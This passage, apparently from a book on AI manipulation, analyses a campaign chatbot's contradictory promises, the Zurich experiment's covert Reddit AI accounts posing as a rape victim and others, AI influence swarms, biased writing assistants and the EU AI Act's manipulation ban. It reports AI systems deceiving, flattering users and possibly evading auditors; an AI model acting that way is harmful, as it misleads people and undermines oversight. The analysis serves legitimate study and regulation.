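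The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 judges a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If a business directs the practice at a particular group, or could have foreseen its effect on people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test uses the average member of that group. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, the test is whether a claim is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and this standard also adjusts to the group the seller targets. For instance, a claim to cure cancer must be judged as a terminally ill person might reasonably take it.

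This kind of test protects businesses from customers who misread a plain statement. It also protects customers, since a regulator can act against a misleading advertisement without proving that it deceived any particular person.

In a private conversation, the group may be a single person. Suppose Harold, a retired homeowner, reads that Holt's rebate "will cut your property tax" and concludes that he will never pay property tax again. As the only member of the group, Harold is also its average member. If the test is applied to him exactly as he is, the campaign is at fault for any misunderstanding he has, however strange, and the standard no longer protects anyone who speaks clearly.

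The alternative is to ask what a reasonable person with Harold's background knowledge would have understood from the same conversation. By that test, the campaign is not at fault for his conclusion. But suppose Harold had written, "So I'd stop paying altogether?" and the chatbot had answered, "You'd finally get the relief you deserve." A reasonable person could easily take that for a yes. The effect would also have been foreseeable, because Harold's message would have shown that he was confused.

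The second version is better because it ties a campaign's duties to what its system has learned about the voter. A campaign cannot detect a reader's confusion through a leaflet, but if its chatbot records people's worries to respond to them, it can hardly claim that their misunderstandings were a surprise. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive already accepts that the test for a highly personalised practice can take the perspective of the single person concerned. The guidance alone does not settle how far the test should take account of that person's own unreasonableness.

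Proof also becomes harder. A regulator can find out how people understand an advertisement by showing it to several hundred of them. It could also show people Harold's conversation and ask what they would have concluded, but this would cost about as much as testing the advertisement and would settle the question for only one voter.

Even a perfect test for messages sent to one person would miss what Holt's campaign did. A reasonable parent would correctly understand the promise of free childcare, and a reasonable homeowner would correctly understand the promise of a rebate. Each reply would pass on its own, so the fault can be found only by reading the replies together.

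### Opening private conversations to scrutiny

The simplest remedy is to tell voters that they are texting with AI, which some states already require. This helps people judge what kind of attention they are getting, but it can also hurt campaigns. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. In both countries, people found outreach by an AI chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than outreach by a human, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Of the six measures, only willingness to take part did not follow this pattern. People also rated outreach that openly aimed to persuade worse than outreach that aimed to inform.

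These were reactions to a description, and people may feel differently once a chatbot has answered their question. Missey told Campaigns & Elections that, anecdotally, some voters have longer conversations when they know they are talking to an AI. Still, the results suggest why a campaign might not disclose its use of AI unless the law requires it, and why, as Javaid reports, many clients of these companies do not want publicity. Disclosure would not have exposed Holt's two promises, because every parent and homeowner could have known they were talking to an AI working for her without knowing what it had told anyone else.

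Meta has kept a public library of political advertisements since 2018, and a journalist can search it for a candidate who tells two groups different things. The library works because thousands of people see the same advertisement, so one entry covers them all. An archive of AI canvassing conversations would need one entry per voter, and the entries would contain what people had confided about their health, debts and families. Deleting the voter's messages would not be enough to protect their privacy, because a reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear about your husband's diagnosis" also reveals what they confided.

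A workable archive would therefore have two parts. The public could see the opening texts, the approved material and the instructions, none of which contain anything about individual voters. The campaign would have to keep the conversations and give an election authority access to them. Keeping them should cost little, because companies already analyse conversations to report on voters' concerns. Campaigns would object to publishing their instructions, which they regard as trade secrets, but their opponents can already see the scripts of their television advertisements.

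The authority could read a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. If a fraction p of conversations contains some fault, a random sample of n has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100, but only a 26 per cent chance if the fault occurs in one in 1,000. Sampling is therefore a good way to find habitual faults, but it can easily miss rare but serious ones, such as dangerous advice given to a single voter.

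Each of Holt's two contradictory promises appeared in 5 per cent of her chatbot's conversations, so a random sample of only 100 would have about a 99 per cent chance of including both. The reader might still miss the contradiction, because each promise looks innocent on its own. To find it, the reader would have to list every commitment in the sample by subject and compare the entries, instead of marking each conversation as acceptable or not. The authority would also have to draw the sample itself, since a campaign could otherwise choose its most careful conversations.

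Auditors could supplement the sample by texting the chatbot themselves, first as a parent and then as a homeowner. This method avoids the privacy problem and can show how the chatbot would answer people who have not yet texted it. It is less reliable if the chatbot can detect testers or replies only to numbers on the campaign's list.

All of this has to happen quickly, because the Wisconsin conversations took place in the last weeks before the vote and a report a month later would have come too late for opponents to respond. Sampling the texts daily during the final weeks would help, but preventing the contradiction would take less work. A law could require a campaign to publish a list of the commitments its chatbot may make, with the cost of each, before the chatbot sends or answers a text. Holt's staff would then have had to list the childcare plan and the rebate on the same page, with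 $300 million beside each.

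## Covert AI accounts and the appearance of public agreement

The Wisconsin text told voters they were dealing with a virtual assistant. On a public forum, an AI account can pose as a member of the public and mislead people about what others think, as well as about the issue. If Tonya reads twenty comments supporting the library tax, she learns some arguments for it and concludes that twenty people support it. If one operator generated all the comments, that conclusion is false, though the arguments may still be good.

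### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly entered these debates with AI accounts that posed as people. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

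1. The system assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.
2. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
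3. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the accounts posted them after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

Personalised replies received a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and community-aligned ones 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for replies by ordinary users. Using personal information therefore made no clear difference, much as Hackenburg and Margetts found with tailored political messages.

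These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The accounts had replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the rest had disappeared from the forum. Each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates before it was posted, whereas the human figure includes replies that people wrote hastily. Users also award deltas partly out of courtesy, and nobody measured their opinions before and after. Still, the personalised replies did better than 98 per cent of the forum's most experienced persuaders, and according to the draft, no user ever suggested that AI had written them.

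Many of the accounts invented a life story. The forum's moderators, whose statement appears in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. In 43 per cent of them, the account claimed a personal identity or experience. The researchers who ran the experiment did not randomise these claims, so it cannot show whether the claims made the replies more persuasive.

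The account posing as a black man gave readers an argument against the movement and evidence that at least one black man had come to this view. Readers could judge the argument without knowing who had made it, but they had to take the evidence on trust, and it was false. The comment was therefore manipulative on the trickery account, however good its argument was. It was also manipulative on the hidden-influence account, since readers didn't know they were part of an attempt to find out what would move them.

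Human reviewers approved each comment, including false testimony about rape. They were looking for harmful content and evidently didn't think this testimony was harmful.

### Consent and the response

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instruction in which they falsely told the user-profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

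The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. When the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The results have never appeared in a journal, and the draft doesn't name the researchers.

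That left it unclear who should be held responsible for the experiment. An official considering a data protection inquiry told SWI swissinfo.ch that she did not yet know whether the university, the faculty or individual researchers had run the experiment. A forum member who wanted an apology for the invented rape survivor could write to the university or to the researchers' anonymous email address, but could not find out who the researchers were.

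### How false agreement persuades

The Zurich accounts mostly worked alone, posting about one comment in each discussion. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes what many accounts could do together. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, and can operate across platforms with little human oversight. Such a swarm could make it seem that people from many different groups had independently reached the same view. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) describes this "synthetic consensus" as "the illusion that everyone agrees".

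People are often right to be influenced by what others think. Suppose Tonya has no idea whether the new library would be well used, and each of her neighbours, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Ten of them comment online. Eight say it would be well used and two say it wouldn't. Each comment in favour multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each comment against divides them by 1.5. Together they give odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, so Tonya should be 92 per cent confident that it would be.

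Now suppose that six of the eight favourable comments came from the library committee's AI. The committee would have posted them whatever the truth, so they are no evidence. The other four comments are evenly split, so Tonya should be back at 50 per cent. She treated the six comments as independent when they had one source, but she had no way of knowing that, so her reasoning wasn't at fault.

This differs from how personalised messages and hidden instructions can mislead. All six comments could be accurate and well argued. Even the impression of public opinion could be accurate, if most people in town want the library. Tonya would still be more confident than her evidence warranted, because she would have counted one campaign as six people.

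The effect also spreads through honest people. If Tonya tells her neighbour that everyone online seems to want the library, she is reporting what she saw, but her neighbour gets the same mistaken impression without having seen a fake account.

### What influence operations have done so far

Fake accounts are much older than language models. During the 2016 American election, people working for Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of this material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would not capture.

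Operators now use AI for parts of this work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one that had used ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles, while the Russian one ran a fake Latin American think tank with help from people who did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who ran accounts under the identities of invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

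Large numbers of accounts and posts don't require sophisticated AI. The security firm Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) tracked a Russian operation aimed at elections in the United States, Israel and France. More than 50 fake personas each posted once, and over 1,000 other accounts spread those posts an estimated 150,000 times in three days. Most of the copies were gone by the end of the week as X suspended accounts, and the original posts drew little genuine engagement. The firm describes profiles that were created in bulk and posted without adding text, which sounds more like ordinary automation than a swarm that holds conversations.

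*AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, says that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input. This may be the closest thing to a swarm so far. A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, where people supply local knowledge and strategy while AI supplies volume, translation and consistent personas.

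Many of the most alarming possibilities are therefore forecasts, such as swarms that run thousands of experiments an hour, stay in online communities for years, or drive critics out of public life with tailored abuse. The *Science* article says its pathways to harm are conditional and depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. There is least evidence on whether any of this changes people's minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified in one operation received little or no visible response.

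Covert accounts can create a false appearance of consensus only if people see their posts, and few of these accounts have found an audience. The Zurich accounts reached readers more easily because they joined a forum where people had asked to hear opposing views and were bound to read the replies.

### A writing assistant that leans one way

AI can also distort people's picture of public opinion even when every account belongs to a real person. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied tools that polish people's posts, like one that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the meaning. Every model consistently shifted the opinions in one direction on at least some topics. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts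 more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

To find out what such edits might do across a network, the researchers adapted a standard model from mathematical sociology. An opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each person i revises theirs in rounds:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's original opinion, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep giving it. The rest of the weight goes to what they read. Wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention given to person j, and f is the AI's edit, which turns j's actual opinion into the one in j's post. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post a fixed fraction of the way towards its own neutral point.

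Suppose the average opinion of the library tax is 0.45, slightly against, and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3. Friends influence each other equally, and everyone posts through an AI that moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The average post is then 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.485, so the first round of editing adds 0.035. After reading these posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.485, or about 0.475. Their next posts start from this new average, and the AI edits them too. The average opinion rises to 0.49, then 0.50, and settles at about 0.516, slightly in favour of the tax. The total shift is nearly twice the 0.035 added by the first round of editing.

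The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness | Final average opinion | Total shift, relative to one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 4.7 times |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 1.9 times |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.6 times |

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits based on the Gemma model's. When 60 per cent of users posted through the AI, average opinion on abortion shifted up to 8.9 times as far as a single edit would have moved it. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority.

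The opinions in these simulations were invented, and the model leaves out much that could weaken the effect. It has no news, no opposing campaign, and no one who reacts against what they read. People who use the AI accept every edit. Readers take each post as its author's real opinion, although real readers might notice how enthusiastic polished posts sound and learn to discount them. The model shows that small edits can accumulate, but measuring how much they do would require a large study on a real platform, which the researchers call for.

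Nobody in the example manipulates Tonya. Her friends chose to post the edited versions, and the company offered a tool for better writing. The lean in the edits could be unintended, as ChatGPT's flattery was, but nothing suggests that the lean exists because it sways readers, so it fails the second part of Pepp and colleagues' test. Tonya still has a mistaken picture of what her friends think, as does everybody else.

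A platform could also choose the direction of the bias. The researchers tested X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to other people's posts, on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice posts 35 per cent of the time and the pro-life posts most of the time. The researchers traced the imbalance to one line in X's published instructions, in which X asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". When they removed that line, they could no longer detect a bias. The line doesn't mention abortion, so it is poor evidence that anyone wanted this result. But an owner who learned of the effect and kept the line for that reason would be using people's posts to steer other people, which would easily meet the intent condition.

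### Epistemic security

In a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues describe epistemic security as a society's ability to keep producing, sharing and acting on reliable information, even under attack. The report distinguishes adversaries, who interfere with this ability on purpose, from blunderers, who damage it without meaning to. The library committee's fake accounts would make it an adversary, while a company that unintentionally built a writing assistant biased toward one side would be a blunderer.

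In later work on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues stress that a crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently, and coordinated accounts undermine that independence. In their paper on Africa, they consider countries where most people are offline. Only 36 per cent of people in the region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news. A journalist might mistake a false consensus on social media for national opinion and report it on air. Listeners would then hear it from someone they trust, without the clues that might have revealed its origin, and an online correction might never reach them.

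One could conclude that we no longer need the idea of manipulation. Epistemic security covers both the writing assistant and the fake accounts, and it requires no theory of intention. It also focuses on things a government can measure and repair, such as whether people can find out who is speaking. If the aim is to protect public knowledge, it may not matter whether Tonya was manipulated or merely misinformed.

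It does matter to Tonya. Someone on r/changemyview who confided in a supposed fellow rape survivor has a serious complaint against the researchers, whether or not some 1,500 comments damaged a forum of four million people, let alone a society. Under a theory concerned only with the public's knowledge, what happened to this person would count as a tiny part of a mostly negligible harm.

A covert campaign can improve public knowledge even though it deceives people. Suppose a health ministry runs thousands of AI accounts that pose as parents and accurately describe a vaccine's safety. Nobody finds out, false beliefs about the vaccine decline, and people become better at telling good medical sources from bad ones. The campaign has still deceived every parent who thought another parent was sharing her experience.

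Public knowledge can also be damaged without anyone influencing people wrongly, as when a town's only newspaper goes bankrupt or a storm cuts off the internet. Epistemic security explains why these are losses, but another account has to explain why the fake parents acted wrongly.

Epistemic security therefore supplements an account of manipulation instead of replacing it. An account of manipulation describes how an influencer treats the people it tries to influence, and explains who has a complaint and against whom. Epistemic security concerns what a whole population can know. The writing assistant may harm epistemic security without manipulating anyone, so a law that prohibits only manipulation would not cover it.

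A government ministry given the job of protecting public knowledge can silence its critics by ruling that their opinions are harmful. Schroeder and colleagues try to limit this risk by asking platforms to look for coordination and false identity instead of false content. Under this rule, the committee could make any argument it liked for the library, but it could not pose as six different people to do so. However, real campaigners also coordinate, so a detector may mistake a lively residents' group for a swarm.

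### Suspicion between citizens

People can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for fakes. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar illustrate this with Cylons, science-fiction robots that look exactly like humans and can be reprogrammed at any time by a central controller. If some of your fellow citizens might be Cylons, you have less reason to argue with them in good faith, because what you say may make no difference. Even a few Cylons would be enough to spoil public debate if nobody knew who they were.

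Benn and Lazar wrote about people whom targeted advertising and recommender systems might have manipulated. They cite evidence that people tend to think such methods influence others more easily than themselves. If Tonya believes this about voters who support the tax, she may stop listening to them, even though they had good reasons and no campaign changed their minds.

Covert AI accounts can make people doubt that they are talking to other humans. After the Zurich experiment became public, Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether forum members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could still do its job if they didn't. Its members have to take strangers' objections seriously, which is hard when those strangers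 might be bots.

People most readily suspect fake accounts among their opponents, since it is convenient to believe that the other side's supporters aren't real. In *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, examined viral claims that strikes on a Russian company's data centres had silenced bots posing as supporters of Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Russia does run fake accounts, but Graphika found no notable decline in activity.

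Such suspicion can be unfair, because it can fall mostly on real people. Suppose 2 per cent of a forum's accounts are AI, and an alert member spots 80 per cent of them but also wrongly suspects 10 per cent of real people. Out of 1,000 accounts, she will suspect 16 of the 20 AI accounts and 98 of the 980 human ones, so about six in seven of the accounts she suspects will belong to real people.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome being exposed, since exposure confuses people and lets anyone dismiss a critic as a bot. People may then retreat to private groups or rely only on celebrities and well-known brands. They also see a possible benefit, because people who distrust anonymous posts may turn to news organisations that check facts and answer for their mistakes.

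Warnings about AI manipulation could cause the same harm. Someone who reads every week that AI swarms are hijacking democracy might reasonably become less willing to believe that strangers online mean what they say. In the field experiment on basic income, eight weeks of hidden persuasion had little effect on people's views, so alarm about such persuasion might do more damage than the persuasion itself. This is a conjecture, because the experiment tested a chatbot and didn't measure how warnings about chatbots affect trust between citizens.

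Keeping quiet about covert AI accounts to avoid alarming people would be worse than disclosing them. The moderators of r/changemyview could have protected the forum's reputation by never announcing the experiment, but its members would have gone on trusting people who did not exist, and trust helps a society only when it is mostly deserved. A better way to limit alarm is to make warnings specific by saying how many accounts an operation had, how many real people responded, and whether anyone measured a change in opinion.

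Outsiders can seldom supply those details because platforms hold the records of who posted what and who read it. Jaidka and Ahmed could study the Zurich comments only because Reddit allowed their release. Benn and Lazar compare the situation to a country where something in the water may be turning people into Cylons and only one private company can test the water. If platforms regularly gave independent researchers the same access, people would have a better idea of how many of the strangers they argue with online are human.

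## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

European law bans some manipulation by AI, and the ban does not require a human manipulator. It is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as one of nine prohibited practices, along with social scoring and several uses of facial recognition. The ban can apply to anyone who puts a manipulative system on the European market or uses one there, including an American company whose chatbot answers people in Europe.

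### The elements of the ban

A regulator has to establish all of the following:

1. Technique. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or else "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Objective or effect. The technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of its targets.
3. Target. The target is a person or a group of persons.
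4. Impaired decision. The distortion works by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
5. Harm. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these words. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

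The listed techniques fit several accounts of manipulation. Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, are the clearest case of hidden influence. Deceptive techniques give people false or misleading information, which is manipulation on the trickery account. The Commission says that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or vulnerabilities, and that they can qualify as manipulative even if people notice them but cannot resist. Irving's guilt trip would therefore not be exempt merely because Tonya saw what he was doing, though a few reproachful words would hardly meet the ban's other conditions.

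As in consumer law, it is enough to show that the technique is likely to change people's behaviour in more than a minor way. Nobody has to prove that it already has. The Commission also points to a consumer case in which the Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. A chatbot that paltered about the mayor's land could therefore fall under the ban even if each of its claims was true.

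Authorities apply a version of the average-consumer test, but they can look at one specific person if the influence is highly personalised. An informed decision requires knowledge of the options and their risks and benefits. The Commission adds that people should understand how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot understands that, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on what counts as "appreciably" impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.

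The ban is much narrower than any of the philosophical accounts because it requires significant harm. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit is large. A smoker who never agreed to subliminal treatment might still feel manipulated, and she would be right under the hidden-influence account.

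### "Purposefully manipulative" without a human purpose

The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the intent condition. But the European Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". Its examples are a model that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, for which it cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues, and a model that learns them because they get better ratings from people.

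There are three intentions that the law might require, and it treats them differently:

- An intention to harm. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text at its start, say that this is unnecessary.
- An intention to distort behaviour. The words "or the effect" make this unnecessary too.
- An intention to use a manipulative technique. This is where "purposefully" matters.

The phrase "or the effect" does not also settle the last point. The designer of a companion app might deliberately choose a technique that plays on loneliness, without wanting to distort anyone's decisions. A court could require that the technique be chosen deliberately and still read "effect" as covering cases where it distorts decisions unintentionally.

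The better argument for the Commission is grammatical. In Article 5(1)(a), the AI system "deploys" the techniques, so the purpose can belong to the system or the technique instead of a person. The Commission accordingly describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choices, or that "objectively aim" to do so. This is close to the functional intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed. It also makes sense of "purposefully" as a word that excludes accidents.

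The Commission, however, says that "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. This condition is strange, because whether flattery is incidental ought to depend on why the model flatters, not on the provider's precautions. In effect, the Commission has made the definition of a manipulative technique depend partly on how careful the provider was.

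A company accused of manipulation could also point out that the Commission itself says, in the same guidelines, that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. It could add that "purposefully" also applies to deceptive techniques, which the Commission treats as a separate category. I still expect the Commission's reading to prevail, because a ban that required a human purpose would not cover the techniques that AI systems learn by themselves, which are the main reason to have a law about AI manipulation.

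### Flattery and the hidden instruction

The ban already applied when OpenAI released its flattering update, but the rules on fines only took effect in August 2025. If OpenAI released the update today, a regulator could make a fair case that it met the ban's requirement on technique. The model learned to flatter at least partly because users rewarded it, which is almost exactly the Commission's example.

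Harm is harder to establish. Most people who were told that an ordinary idea was brilliant suffered no significant harm. But the ban requires significant harm to only one person, and that harm need only be reasonably likely. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had made a seriously damaging decision because of the flattery, that would have been 5,000 people. The praise for hunger pangs harmed nobody, but someone with a real eating disorder could have received the same reply.

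OpenAI could answer that it withdrew the update within days, which would help reduce any fine. It could also argue that the flattery was incidental, but that argument is weaker because the Commission excuses incidental behaviour only when the provider has taken precautions, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

If a provider gave its European customers' chatbot the secret instruction about basic income from the experiment by Velez and colleagues, it would clearly be trying to influence people by a method they could not see. (The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so the experiment itself is a poor test.) The provider would probably meet the requirement of an objective, even though the effect was tiny. A regulator would have to identify a decision, such as a vote, because a change of opinion alone does not fit the text easily. It would also have to identify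 a significant harm, which is hard to see here because someone who becomes slightly more favourable to basic income has not lost money or fallen ill.

So the ban applies more clearly to the unintended flattery than to the deliberate instruction, although the intent condition would suggest the opposite. The subject of an instruction matters more than its secrecy. The same technique could easily cause significant harm if a provider secretly told its chatbot to steer cancer patients towards a useless supplement.

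### Small harms to many people

An AI shopping assistant might mislead three million people into paying €4 each for insurance they would otherwise have refused. Each person's loss would be small, but together they would lose €12 million, the same total as in a scam that took €12,000 from each of 1,000 pensioners.

The ban was made for cases like the scam. Whether it covers the insurance is unclear, because the European Commission lists the number of people affected as a factor in deciding whether harm is significant, but also says that the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". Together, these statements suggest that the number of people affected can decide a borderline case, but that millions of trivial losses do not add up to significant harm.

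Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish agency that enforces the ban, describes the threshold differently. Its leaflet *Forbudt brug af AI* says the harm must be serious either for the individual or because it affects many people. That threshold would cover the insurance case. It also fits the Act at least as well as the Commission's version, since the Act mentions significant harm to a group, and a group can lose a great deal even if each member loses little. But the leaflet is only a summary, so the agency may not have meant to disagree with the Commission.

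European consumer law would probably cover the insurance case anyway, because it has no threshold of significant harm. Elections are less well protected. A misleading message might gain 10,000 votes in the statewide library campaign, yet the average voter would make the same decision without it. The Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic, and mentions harm to society only as something that may compound these. A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires explicit consent for targeting online advertisements with personal data, and makes advertisers disclose the targeting and any use of AI in it. Under those rules, voters would learn more about how a message reached them, but it could still mislead them.

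### Provider, deployer and client

Both providers and deployers can break the ban. According to the European Commission, providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and exclude prohibited uses in their terms. An organisation is a deployer if it takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. Deployers must not use a system manipulatively, even if the provider's terms allow it.

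In the library campaign, the deployer would be the committee, not the volunteer who typed the instruction, because people who work within an organisation's procedures and under its control do not count as deployers. That exemption might not cover the employee who, according to xAI, bypassed its review to change Grok's prompt. xAI would still be responsible for Grok because it both developed and ran the chatbot.

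The Act has no category for a client who commissions persuasion. If a property developer pays an agency for each voter it persuades to support the library and doesn't ask about its methods, the agency is the deployer because it chooses the system and decides how to use it. An organisation that has contractors run a system on its behalf remains the deployer if it keeps responsibility and control, but this client has kept neither, and it lowers its legal risk by asking fewer questions. A better rule would hold a client responsible along with its agency if the client set the target, paid for results and could have found out how the agency got them.

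Several parties can be at fault for the same message. When Dana Holt's chatbot promised the same surplus to two groups, her campaign had supplied the conflicting plans, and the company that built the chatbot could have added a check for conflicting promises. The Commission says that duties should depend on who is best placed to prevent the harm, which here makes the campaign responsible for the budget and the company responsible for the software. Neither should be able to excuse itself by blaming the other. Both are at fault if each could have prevented the false promise by taking reasonable care.

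### Intent, negligence and strict liability

Regulators can fine companies under the AI Act, but people who want compensation must seek it under other laws. A law can make someone liable for manipulation on three grounds, and each requires different evidence.

| Ground | What the accuser must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody meant to manipulate | System prompts, records of who edited them, staff messages |
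| Negligence | A careful company would have foreseen the risk and reduced it | Earlier research, tests run or skipped, warnings from testers |
| Strict liability | The system was defective or manipulative and caused the harm, however careful the company was | Conversation records, comparisons of model versions, the victim's later decisions |

An intent standard works for hidden instructions, because somebody has to write them and software normally records the change, but it would miss the flattering update. A negligence standard works well for that update, since published research had already made the risk foreseeable. However, the company holds the evidence, and a company that never tests for manipulation has no embarrassing results to hand over. Courts should therefore treat the failure to run an obvious test as evidence of negligence.

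Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the company was careless, but they would still have to prove that its chatbot caused the harm. Tonya could show the conversation in which a chatbot called her candle shop inspired, and the resignation letter she sent an hour later. The company would reply that she had hated her job for years. A voter would have even less evidence, because nobody can tell which one voter in 200 changed their vote.

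The ban in Article 5(1)(a) works more like a negligence rule than strict liability. It does not require intent, since an effect is enough, but the European Commission also considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures. Under the Act, authorities consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set the fine, which can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

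The EU has strict liability for defective products. A revised directive extends it to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data. It does not cover lost wages unless they result from such damage, and it does not cover the harm of being misled as a voter. The Commission also proposed rules to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

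This division seems roughly right. A company whose chatbot encourages someone to starve can insure against the claim and spread the cost over its customers, as a car maker does with faulty brakes. Strict liability for political persuasion would be a mistake, because every good argument changes some minds and the losing side can always say that the change was harmful. Negligence is a better standard there, because a campaign can defend itself by showing that it checked what its chatbot told people.

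### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a Commission statement that lists "harmful manipulation" among these risks, alongside chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

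In 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition doesn't require significant harm to any individual, so the duty can cover small effects on many people, which the ban may miss. Providers also have to consider how a model could be used to manipulate people, even if no one has used it that way yet.

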